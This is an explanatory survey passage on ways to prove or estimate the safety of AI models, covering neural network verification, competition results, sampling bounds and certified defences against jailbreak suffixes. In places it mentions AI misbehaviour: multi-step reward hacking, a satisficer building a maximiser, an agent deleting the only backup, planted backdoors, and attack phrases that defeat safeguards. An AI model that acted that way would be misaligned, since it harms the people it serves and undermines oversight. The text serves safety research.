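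Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do prove a bound for language-model agents, by limiting observed harm instead of impact. Several weaker models score each action that the agent proposes. The penalty Δ is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. The system picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is the agent's own score, and raises λ after harm or lowers it after a harmless step. After n steps, the average harm is at most:

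α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

Here α is the target rate, λ₀ is the starting value of λ, λ̄ is a value high enough that the system always picks the default, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 5%, λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 1 and η = 0.1, the bound is 16% after 100 steps and 5.1% after 10,000.

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an attacker. It assumes that the default never does harm, that the system observes harm after each step, and that every action other than the default gets some penalty. If the weaker models give a harmful action the same score as the default, no value of λ will rule that action out.

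In one text adventure game with labelled ethical violations, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produced violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% over 100 steps, compared with 21.5% for an unrestricted agent. The method also kept harmful code changes close to the target rates in a programming test. But it adjusts only after harm happens, so it is better suited to frequent, minor and visible harms. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

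### Good-enough goals and short horizons

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. If the sandwich robot's threshold is a 99.9% chance of success, it may just make the sandwich, but it may also choose the plan with a 99.9999% chance. MIRI mentions another well-known objection, that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since this can be a very effective way to reach a threshold. A proof that a system satisfices therefore doesn't limit its side effects. A quantilizer is less likely to build a maximiser, provided that doing so is rare under its base distribution.

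Short planning horizons give a system less reason to carry out elaborate schemes. In myopic training, developers update the model only on results within a limited period. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that Farquhar and colleagues combined this with approval from an overseer and avoided multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents. However, a single step can still do lasting damage. For example, an agent that needs disk space now might delete the only backup of a company's records.

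Approval can also reintroduce long-term goals, because an overseer may approve a step for what it will lead to later. A short horizon in training does not prove that the trained model ignores the more distant future. The prover would have to show this for the weights themselves, even if the design also isolates the agent from the outside world during each task.

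## Proving properties of trained weights

Most of the theorems so far concern idealised agents, and applying them to a language model requires proving something about its weights. Researchers in neural network verification already prove theorems about the weights of smaller networks. They treat the weights as fixed numbers, choose a region of inputs, and calculate limits on every output the network can produce from that region. If those limits exclude all bad outputs, no input in the region can produce one, even an input nobody has tested.

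### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A unit is active when its input is positive. The property to prove is y ≤ 3.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper bound on each quantity through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 3. No input reaches it, because h₁ equals 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ equals 2 only when x₂ = −1.

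Splitting the problem by which units are active gives a better answer, because the network is linear within each case.

| h₁ | h₂ | y equals | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, which proves the property with a margin. No tighter upper bound is possible because y equals 2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. But a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check.

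Linear relaxation avoids the cases by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Using this line for both units gives:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. This proves y ≤ 3 in one pass but cannot prove y ≤ 2.5.

Branch and bound combines the two ideas by splitting only where the relaxation is too loose. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the method first splits on h₁. If h₁ is inactive, y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which proves that case. If h₁ is active, the relaxed bound still reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the method also splits on h₂, which lowers the bound to 2. The proof needs three cases instead of four, and the reduction can be far greater in a large network.

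One can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of x₂ into slices of width w lowers the interval bound to 2 + w, so two slices are enough to prove y ≤ 3. This works well with a few inputs, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and halving the range of each would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ regions.

Other methods track sets of values with more flexible shapes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes the zonotope, a set defined by a centre and several directions. Each point in the set is reached by starting at the centre and moving along each direction by some amount between −1 and 1. Several units can share a direction, so common terms cancel, as x₂ did above.

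A verifier is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. Relaxation alone is incomplete because it can return "unknown" even when the property is true, as it does for y ≤ 2.5. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes complete methods as precise but needing more computation. A complete verifier also returns "unknown" if it runs out of time, and a judge should count "unknown" from either kind of verifier as no proof.

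### Collision avoidance for drones

The field's classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers worried that the table was too large for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to replace it. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each one takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

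*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified these networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that violates the property. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases, active and inactive, only after repairing it five times. Splitting all 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The slowest property took about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing across 41 networks.

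Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One requires a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, and Reluplex proved it for the network in question in about five hours. Reluplex proved six of the ten on every network tested, found counterexamples to two, and ran out of time on at least some networks for the other two. Its arithmetic was subject to rounding errors, so even the properties it proved are not strictly guaranteed to hold.

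The counterexamples show how a specification can change after a proof attempt fails. One property, which failed on 35 networks, required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers later decided this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The other counterexample revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which they planned to fix by retraining. Anyone judging a proof should check whether the researchers changed the property after failing to prove it, since rewriting a specification is usually easier than repairing a network.

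Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is as hard in the worst case as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Because this result is about the worst case, it doesn't rule out quick proofs about useful networks.

The paper also used local robustness, which has since become the field's standard test. A network is locally robust at an input if changing that input by less than some limit δ never alters the network's answer. Global robustness requires this at every input, and Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks.

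### The 2026 competition

Tools have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools that ran on comparable hardware with a time limit for each problem. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect result. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months using an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

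Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem, including the property on which Reluplex timed out in 2017. Four tools also solved all 100 problems in a benchmark that encodes logical formulas with up to 100 variables as networks, so NP-completeness did not prevent them from solving problems of that size.

The table gives the winner's results on five of the benchmarks.

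| Networks | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | Up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

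VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. Its 18 properties ranged from changes to a single pixel to small changes across the whole image. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The lattice networks are large, but they take only two inputs and have a structure that makes verification fast. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks also exclude the easiest problems, so the success rates in the table aren't directly comparable.

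Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it lowers accuracy. One set of image classifiers in the competition used some of the best methods for this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one of them classified 57.2% of images correctly. For 35.5% of images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 8/255 of its full range. With a limit of 2/255, the figures were 83.5% and 66.0%. Ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on these images, so a prover who relied on such training would have trouble meeting the requirement of equal performance.

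Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The highest count was 955, largely because of a late bug in how one tool wrote out its counterexamples, but two other tools had 94 and 58. The competition does not yet require a tool to supply a checkable proof when it reports that a property holds, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Without such a proof, the verdict depends on the whole verifier being free of bugs, so a judge should not accept it as a formal proof.

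### What attention adds

Leading language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to pass information between tokens. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The score between one token's query and another's key is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

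wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The output is the average of the values, using these weights.

Attention is harder to bound than an ordinary layer because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, while an ordinary layer multiplies such quantities only by fixed weights. Suppose a query entry and a key entry both equal t, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product, t², lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1. A single attention score sums many such products, and the excess width of their intervals adds up too.

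Softmax causes further trouble because every attention weight depends on every score. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Considering each range separately would allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so one could not prove that the first token always gets the most attention. The proof succeeds once it uses the constraint that the weights must add up to 1, because they can then only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

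*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest possible softmax bound based on the ranges of the scores alone, along with a fast way to calculate it. Tighter bounds would have to track how the scores vary together, or how they vary with the values. The paper tests its method on attention models for small images such as handwritten digits.

### Transformers in 2026

The two vision transformers in the competition are tiny. To make verification feasible, their designers used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The models classify about 60% of their images correctly. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN proved robustness to changes of 1/255 in only 123 of the 200 test cases.

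Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases. This result deserves little weight because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with a known counterexample, so a faulty tool that always output "proved" would also have scored 200. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

The competition problem closest to chatbot safety involves two text classifiers. One identifies users who are asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a classifier with about 4,000 weights takes as input. The verifier examines only the classifier, so the theorems don't cover the language model. Each property covers the smallest box containing the lists for a set of rewordings of one sentence. The two best tools proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the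 other 662. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and a proof doesn't cover new rewordings that fall outside the box.

Zhang and colleagues worked with the complete GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. They certified that its next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input tokens change slightly. They believe this is the first such end-to-end result for a model of that size. But the largest changes in their standard tests were 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn one token into its nearest neighbour, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word.

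The argument also has a gap when it covers several layers, because Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They have a fully proved bound, but it is looser and they did not use it for the main results. Their searches found no counterexamples in 450 trials, which is good evidence, but under strict criteria the multi-layer certificates are estimates. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes for each. Attacks failed on 90.9% of cases, so at most that share could be robust.

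Ladner and Althoff (2026) state in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that existing verifiers do not yet scale to the full GPT-2 language model. They verified it one layer at a time, using sets of internal values built from examples instead of carrying an input region through the whole network. They also found that GPT-2 changes its next-token prediction for 21% of paraphrases that replace one word with a synonym. A better verifier could not prove that GPT-2 is robust to those paraphrases, because the claim is false.

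Ladner and Althoff mainly examine whether people can trust readable descriptions of a model's internal activity. Researchers often train a simpler network to imitate one layer, label its features, and read the active labels as a description of what the model is doing. In Ladner and Althoff's example, a request about growing a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture". When a word is replaced with a synonym, the main features concern workplace culture instead, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. A prover who defines harm or honesty in terms of such features therefore has to prove that the simpler network matches the model throughout E. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant flaws in some models that no feasible inspection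 will find.

Input length is less of a barrier for some alternatives to transformers. Recurrent models, for example, update a fixed-size memory as they read, and *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) gives certificates for such models that hold for inputs of any length. None of the certificates failed when the researchers rechecked them with an allowance for rounding errors.

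### Compact proofs

Someone who understands how a network works might be able to write a much shorter proof about all of its inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this by reverse-engineering small transformers and using what they learned to prove lower bounds on accuracy.

The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 models, each with one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could run every one. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

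The models solve the task by giving larger numbers more attention and then copying the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 20 and 19, 20 gets about 77% of the attention that goes to the pair.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a bound b from the weights and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by how much computation the program needs. They wrote 102 versions, and the table shows five of them.

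| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of one part | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, relies on attention producing an average. Consider the input 5, 9, 40, 12. The largest number is 40, and the model gives its answer at the last position, which holds 12. Roughly, if the model is right when the other two positions both hold 5 and when they both hold 9, it is also right when they hold one of each. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The proof takes about four million times less computation than running every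 input, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower.

Sub-cubic proofs find the worst case for each part of the model separately, which avoids checking every combination of three numbers. This has the same weakness as the intervals in the hand-worked network, because the worst cases may occur for different inputs. Suppose one part contributes n to the score and another contributes −n, where n is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −10. The averaging trick moves the predictable effect of n from one part to the other before taking minimums. In the experiment, it doubled the proved accuracy.

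The number of unexplained dimensions is how many numbers one would still need to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming that the structure used in the proof is correct. A proof that runs the model on every input explains none of its behaviour, so it leaves 2³⁰ dimensions unexplained, one score for each of 64 possible answers on each of 2²⁴ inputs. Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. Models that fitted the simple explanation better also tended to have tighter bounds, even when the proofs were equally long.

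The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation left out. Attention scores in these models depend almost entirely on one pattern, which is about 620 times stronger than the next. The scores come from multiplying several matrices (tables of weights), and each matrix contains a little apparent noise around the main pattern. The noise stays small in the actual product, but a proof that doesn't multiply out the matrices has to assume that the noise combines in the worst possible way, and the resulting bound was useless.

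A simpler case shows why this gets worse with size. A hundred independent errors of ±0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but the worst case is 1. With a million errors, the typical total is about 10 and the worst case is 10,000. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. They suggest researchers may have to settle for heuristic guarantees about typical cases, which would not be proofs.

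Even the good bounds are averages over all inputs. A model with a proved accuracy of 95.31% could still fail on as many as 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof does not identify which ones.

Later work has extended the method to other small models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) covers networks that add numbers on a clock face, and formally proves how a layer of ReLU units does its part of the calculation. Ordinary language models have many such layers, but Gross and colleagues' models had none. *Evaluating Explanations* (May 2025) cites two further papers that used compact proofs, and recommends the approach for grading explanations of how networks work. In the near future, the approach may be more useful for that purpose than for safety guarantees.

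### The distance to leading models

A model with a trillion weights would be about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16 and 13 million times the size of the competition's vision transformers. Better hardware and methods could close much of that gap, but the difference in what must be proved is harder to close. A local robustness theorem covers only the inputs near one chosen input, so the 18 theorems about VGG-16 cover 18 small regions, while a safety proof for a chatbot would have to cover every conversation in E.

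*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes checking that an output meets a stated specification from establishing that it is correct about the world, for example that a diagnosis is right. Its certificates are meant to do only the first. The network verifiers in the competition have the same limit, which affects the three safety properties differently.

For value alignment, a prover could attach the specification to the model and verify the combination. One competition benchmark does this for power grids. A network predicts how much each generator should produce, and added layers calculate how far the prediction violates the grid's physical limits. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems. This approach works for power grids because engineers have equations for them. For human values, the added part would be the program J, which nobody has written yet.

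Corrigibility concerns what a system does over many steps. The nearest verified examples are controllers with a safety certificate, a function that marks out a set of safe states. The prover shows that every state in the set obeys the safety constraint and that one step from any of them leads to another state in the set. A system that starts in the set therefore stays safe for any number of steps, and the guarantee does not weaken over time as it would with a per-step failure probability. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems of this kind, proving six and refuting six. In these problems, however, each state consists of two to six numbers and the equations of motion are known, whereas the state of a language-model agent includes its whole context, the files it has changed and the people it has written to.

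Task minimisation is probably the easiest of the three to express in a form that verifiers accept, at least in the quantilizer version. The required inequality, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a, compares the outputs of two networks on the same input, and the competition's new specification language allows properties that involve more than one network. But for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the prover would have to establish 50,000 such inequalities for every prompt in E, with both networks the size of a leading model.

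## Deciding whether a probabilistic guarantee counts

A developer who cannot prove that a leading model never misbehaves may still be able to show that it rarely does. In the five-part form of a claim, this means allowing a failure probability d above zero. Most chatbots need this allowance because the last step of a language model, a softmax, gives every token a positive probability. Every possible reply, however harmful, therefore has some chance of appearing unless the software excludes unlikely tokens or filters the result.

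A claim that a model fails at most once in a million conversations can be a proved bound, a confidence statement or an estimate. A proved bound is deduced from the model's weights. A confidence statement is inferred from a random sample by a method with a known error rate. An estimate comes from a calculation that may be accurate but has no proved limit on its error. A judge should find out which of these the developer is offering before considering the number.

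### What three million clean tests show

Suppose testers draw 3 million conversations at random from those a model handles, and find no failures. The 3/n rule for testing a specification applies here too. At a true failure rate of p, n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n = 10⁻⁶

A rate above one in a million would give a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. This raises the upper limit to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Neither version needs prior beliefs about the model, unlike a Bayesian bound on harm.

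The table shows how many clean trials this limit and stricter ones would take for a service that answers a billion queries a day.

| Average failures allowed at a billion queries a day | Required d | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 14 million |
| 1 a day | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 14 billion |
| 1 a year | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1 trillion | 5 trillion |

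Lowering the failure limit d takes many trials, since a limit of one failure a year requires as many trials as three years of traffic. At 95% confidence, the test would pass a model just over the limit one time in 20, which is a poor basis for trusting it where failures could cause severe harm. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% adds comparatively few trials, requiring less than five times as many as 95%.

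The confidence level also holds only if the developer ran the test once. If a developer tests 14 versions that each fail slightly more than once in a million conversations, there is about a 50% chance that at least one passes. The judge therefore needs to know about every attempt.

Similar trials provide less evidence than independent ones. Testers could produce 3 million prompts by rewording each of 3,000 requests 1,000 times. If all versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 3,000 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is about one in 1,000.

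The most serious weakness is that the bound applies only to the distribution the testers sampled. Suppose a certain phrase always defeats the model's safeguards but appears in only one conversation in 10 million. The test has a 74% chance of missing it, but an attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time. Ordinary changes in use can also raise the failure rate. If one type of request causes all the failures and becomes 50 times as common, so do the failures.

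### Bounds for a single prompt

For a given prompt, we can prove limits on the failure probability without sampling, because multiplying the model's next-token probabilities gives the exact probability of a whole reply. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explore a model's replies from the most probable downwards. A checking program classifies each finished reply as acceptable or not. If acceptable replies account for 70% of the probability, unacceptable ones for 5% and unexplored ones for 25%, the chance of an acceptable reply must lie between 70% and 95%.

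Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using 300 deliberately difficult prompts for each of three tasks. They called a prompt safe if the model had at least a 90% chance of giving an acceptable reply. In the toxicity test on Llama 3.3 70B, with replies of up to 32 tokens, the method certified one prompt as safe and 279 as risky, and left 20 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes.

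The method works on large models but is far from proving a failure rate of one in a million. For Qwen3-4B, the model with the most prompts certified safe for toxicity, it left an average of 22% of the probability unresolved. A proof at d = 10⁻⁶ could leave no more than a millionth unresolved, and the number of replies to explore grows rapidly with their length.

Proving that a model is unsafe takes less work, because anyone who finds some harmful replies can add up their probabilities to get a lower limit on the probability of harm. Nazeri and colleagues did this for a small Llama model asked for the ingredients of a bomb, counting a reply as harmful if it named any of three listed chemicals. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful replies. By searching for them with the same budget, they proved that the probability of one was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. A judge could use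 such a search to refute a claimed d of 10⁻⁷.

Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. When they lowered it from 1 to 0.2, their proved minimum fell to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the description of M should include the temperature. Wadhwa and colleagues cover only a temperature of 1.

Some certificates combine limits for individual prompts with a random sample of prompts. For a privacy test, Wadhwa and colleagues paired ordinary requests with hostile instructions and sampled 300 of the resulting prompts. For each of five models, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts had more than a 10% chance of making the model reveal an email address from a leaked set. The 42% figure applies to their collection of hostile prompts, not to everyday use.

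*Lumos* (2025) reports certified ranges for the chance of a safe reply to ten prompts on two small models, using randomly chosen jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards. The best result guaranteed only a 79% chance. Other researchers have certified bias, reading comprehension, the risks of long conversations and agents' choice of tools, mostly by sampling.

### Guarantees that cover attackers

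A random sample can support a guarantee against attackers if the certifier controls the randomness. The standard example is randomised smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applied to image classifiers. The method turns any classifier f into a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it and returns the class that f outputs most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

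Suppose f picks the most common class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g's answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. The theorem holds because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which f would be most sensitive to such a shift and proved that, even for that f, the most common answer stays the same for any change smaller than R.

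Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates a lower limit from copies of the input with random noise added. The result is a theorem with one statistical premise, that p_A is at least as high as the estimated limit. Users cannot change the distribution of the noise, so the guarantee covers every attack within R at the stated confidence.

Running the network so many times takes a lot of compute. If f gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies of an image, then p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ for that one image. The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images, and provably right for all changes smaller than 0.5 on 49%. For changes smaller than 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%.

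In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. The theorem assumes nothing about how the original classifier f works, so f can be a network of any size. But the theorem applies to the smoothed classifier g, so a judge should treat smoothing as a modification of the model.

Deleting words from text can serve a similar purpose to slightly changing pixels in an image. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses deletion to protect a filter that blocks harmful requests. Attackers often add gibberish to a request to get it past such safeguards. The method, erase-and-check, removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to k tokens. It runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter would flag the request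 on its own, adding a suffix of up to k tokens can't stop the method from blocking it, because one of the shortened versions is the request without the suffix.

With Llama 2 as the filter and k = 20, erase-and-check had a certified detection rate of 92% on a standard set of harmful prompts, and it passed 97% of safe ones. Covering suffixes takes only 21 checks per prompt. If attackers can scatter 20 extra tokens through a prompt, bringing its length to 100 tokens, the method has to check more than 5 × 10²⁰ versions of it. The guarantee does not cover reworded requests, and an attacker can choose one of the 8% of requests that the filter misses even without a suffix.

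### Estimates in place of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, is developing estimates that do not need a proof. A proof has to allow for the worst way small unexplained effects could combine, and this requirement made some of Gross and colleagues' compact proofs useless. In its heuristic arguments, ARC instead assumes that effects are independent unless someone has found a connection between them.

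ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. About 3 million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three separate rates, but observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. If the three conditions always occur together, however, the catastrophe's probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

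ARC conjectures that every network has a fairly short explanation of its structure, and that an algorithm given this explanation could estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computing. The algorithm must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Such an algorithm could help with a model that behaves well in tests but would cause harm in rare situations in real use.

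ARC does not require the explanation to be checkable, only that the estimates be accurate on average, including over the randomness of training. A judge would therefore have to trust whoever produced the explanation, which is unnecessary with a formal proof. ARC also expects that it would need to monitor training, because a developer might be able to disguise finished weights so well that no feasible analysis could reveal how they work. An outsider who has only the weights would therefore find the method hard to apply.

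*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares several estimation methods with sampling on transformers of one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, and could run the model only 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured these rates by running each model about 4 billion times.

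Importance sampling did best. It draws inputs that are more likely to produce the token and gives each success less weight to compensate. A method closer to ARC's approach also beat plain sampling. It splits the model's final internal state into two parts and assumes they are independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4 billion artificial ones.

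Importance sampling has to find actual failures, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but it is easy to estimate how often that code appears.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into more common stages, much as a one-in-a-million event could be six successive one-in-ten events. It often did better than the independence method when over- and underestimates counted equally, but the independence method could do better when underestimates counted for more, because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating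 is safer, but neither method gives a proven upper limit on the event's probability.

ARC's best result so far concerns networks with random, untrained weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it. They describe the inputs by statistics such as means and correlations, then calculate how each layer changes them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also estimated probabilities near two in a million with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, from which sampling would almost always have returned zero.

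The most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a related class of networks, the estimator's error is small on average over random weights. This theorem gives no bound for any particular network, and trained weights are far from random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and says the next step, handling trained networks, will likely be much harder.

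*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also raises the problem that an explanation would have to cover any scheming by the model, even if the scheming played no part in its performance, without having to cover every other irrelevant detail. In a 2026 comment there, a researcher who had returned to ARC reported much clearer answers to most of these questions than a year earlier.

### When a stated failure rate is good enough

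Other dangerous industries accept failure probabilities above zero. US aviation regulators aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator has used one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark. Stating the failure probability d openly lets people weigh the risk against the benefits. A guarantee with a small d under realistic assumptions is more useful than one with d = 0 under implausible assumptions.

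The comparison with these industries has limits. Their figures rely heavily on measured failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves, which do not search for weaknesses in the system as an attacker would. For aircraft software, regulators assess how rigorously developers designed and tested it and do not ask for a failure probability. Showing by tests alone that software fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. Language models are more like the software than the pumps, because the same input can trigger the same flaw in every copy.

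This is a strong objection to using an average failure rate as d in open deployment. It does not apply to a bound proved for each situation in E, which holds even for the worst prompt and can be part of a qualifying proof. A confidence statement cannot replace the proof, but it can support one of the proof's assumptions, as it does in randomised smoothing. The developer should then report the confidence level alongside d. ARC's estimates do not qualify, but they could still help a developer decide where to look for failures or give a reason not to release a model.

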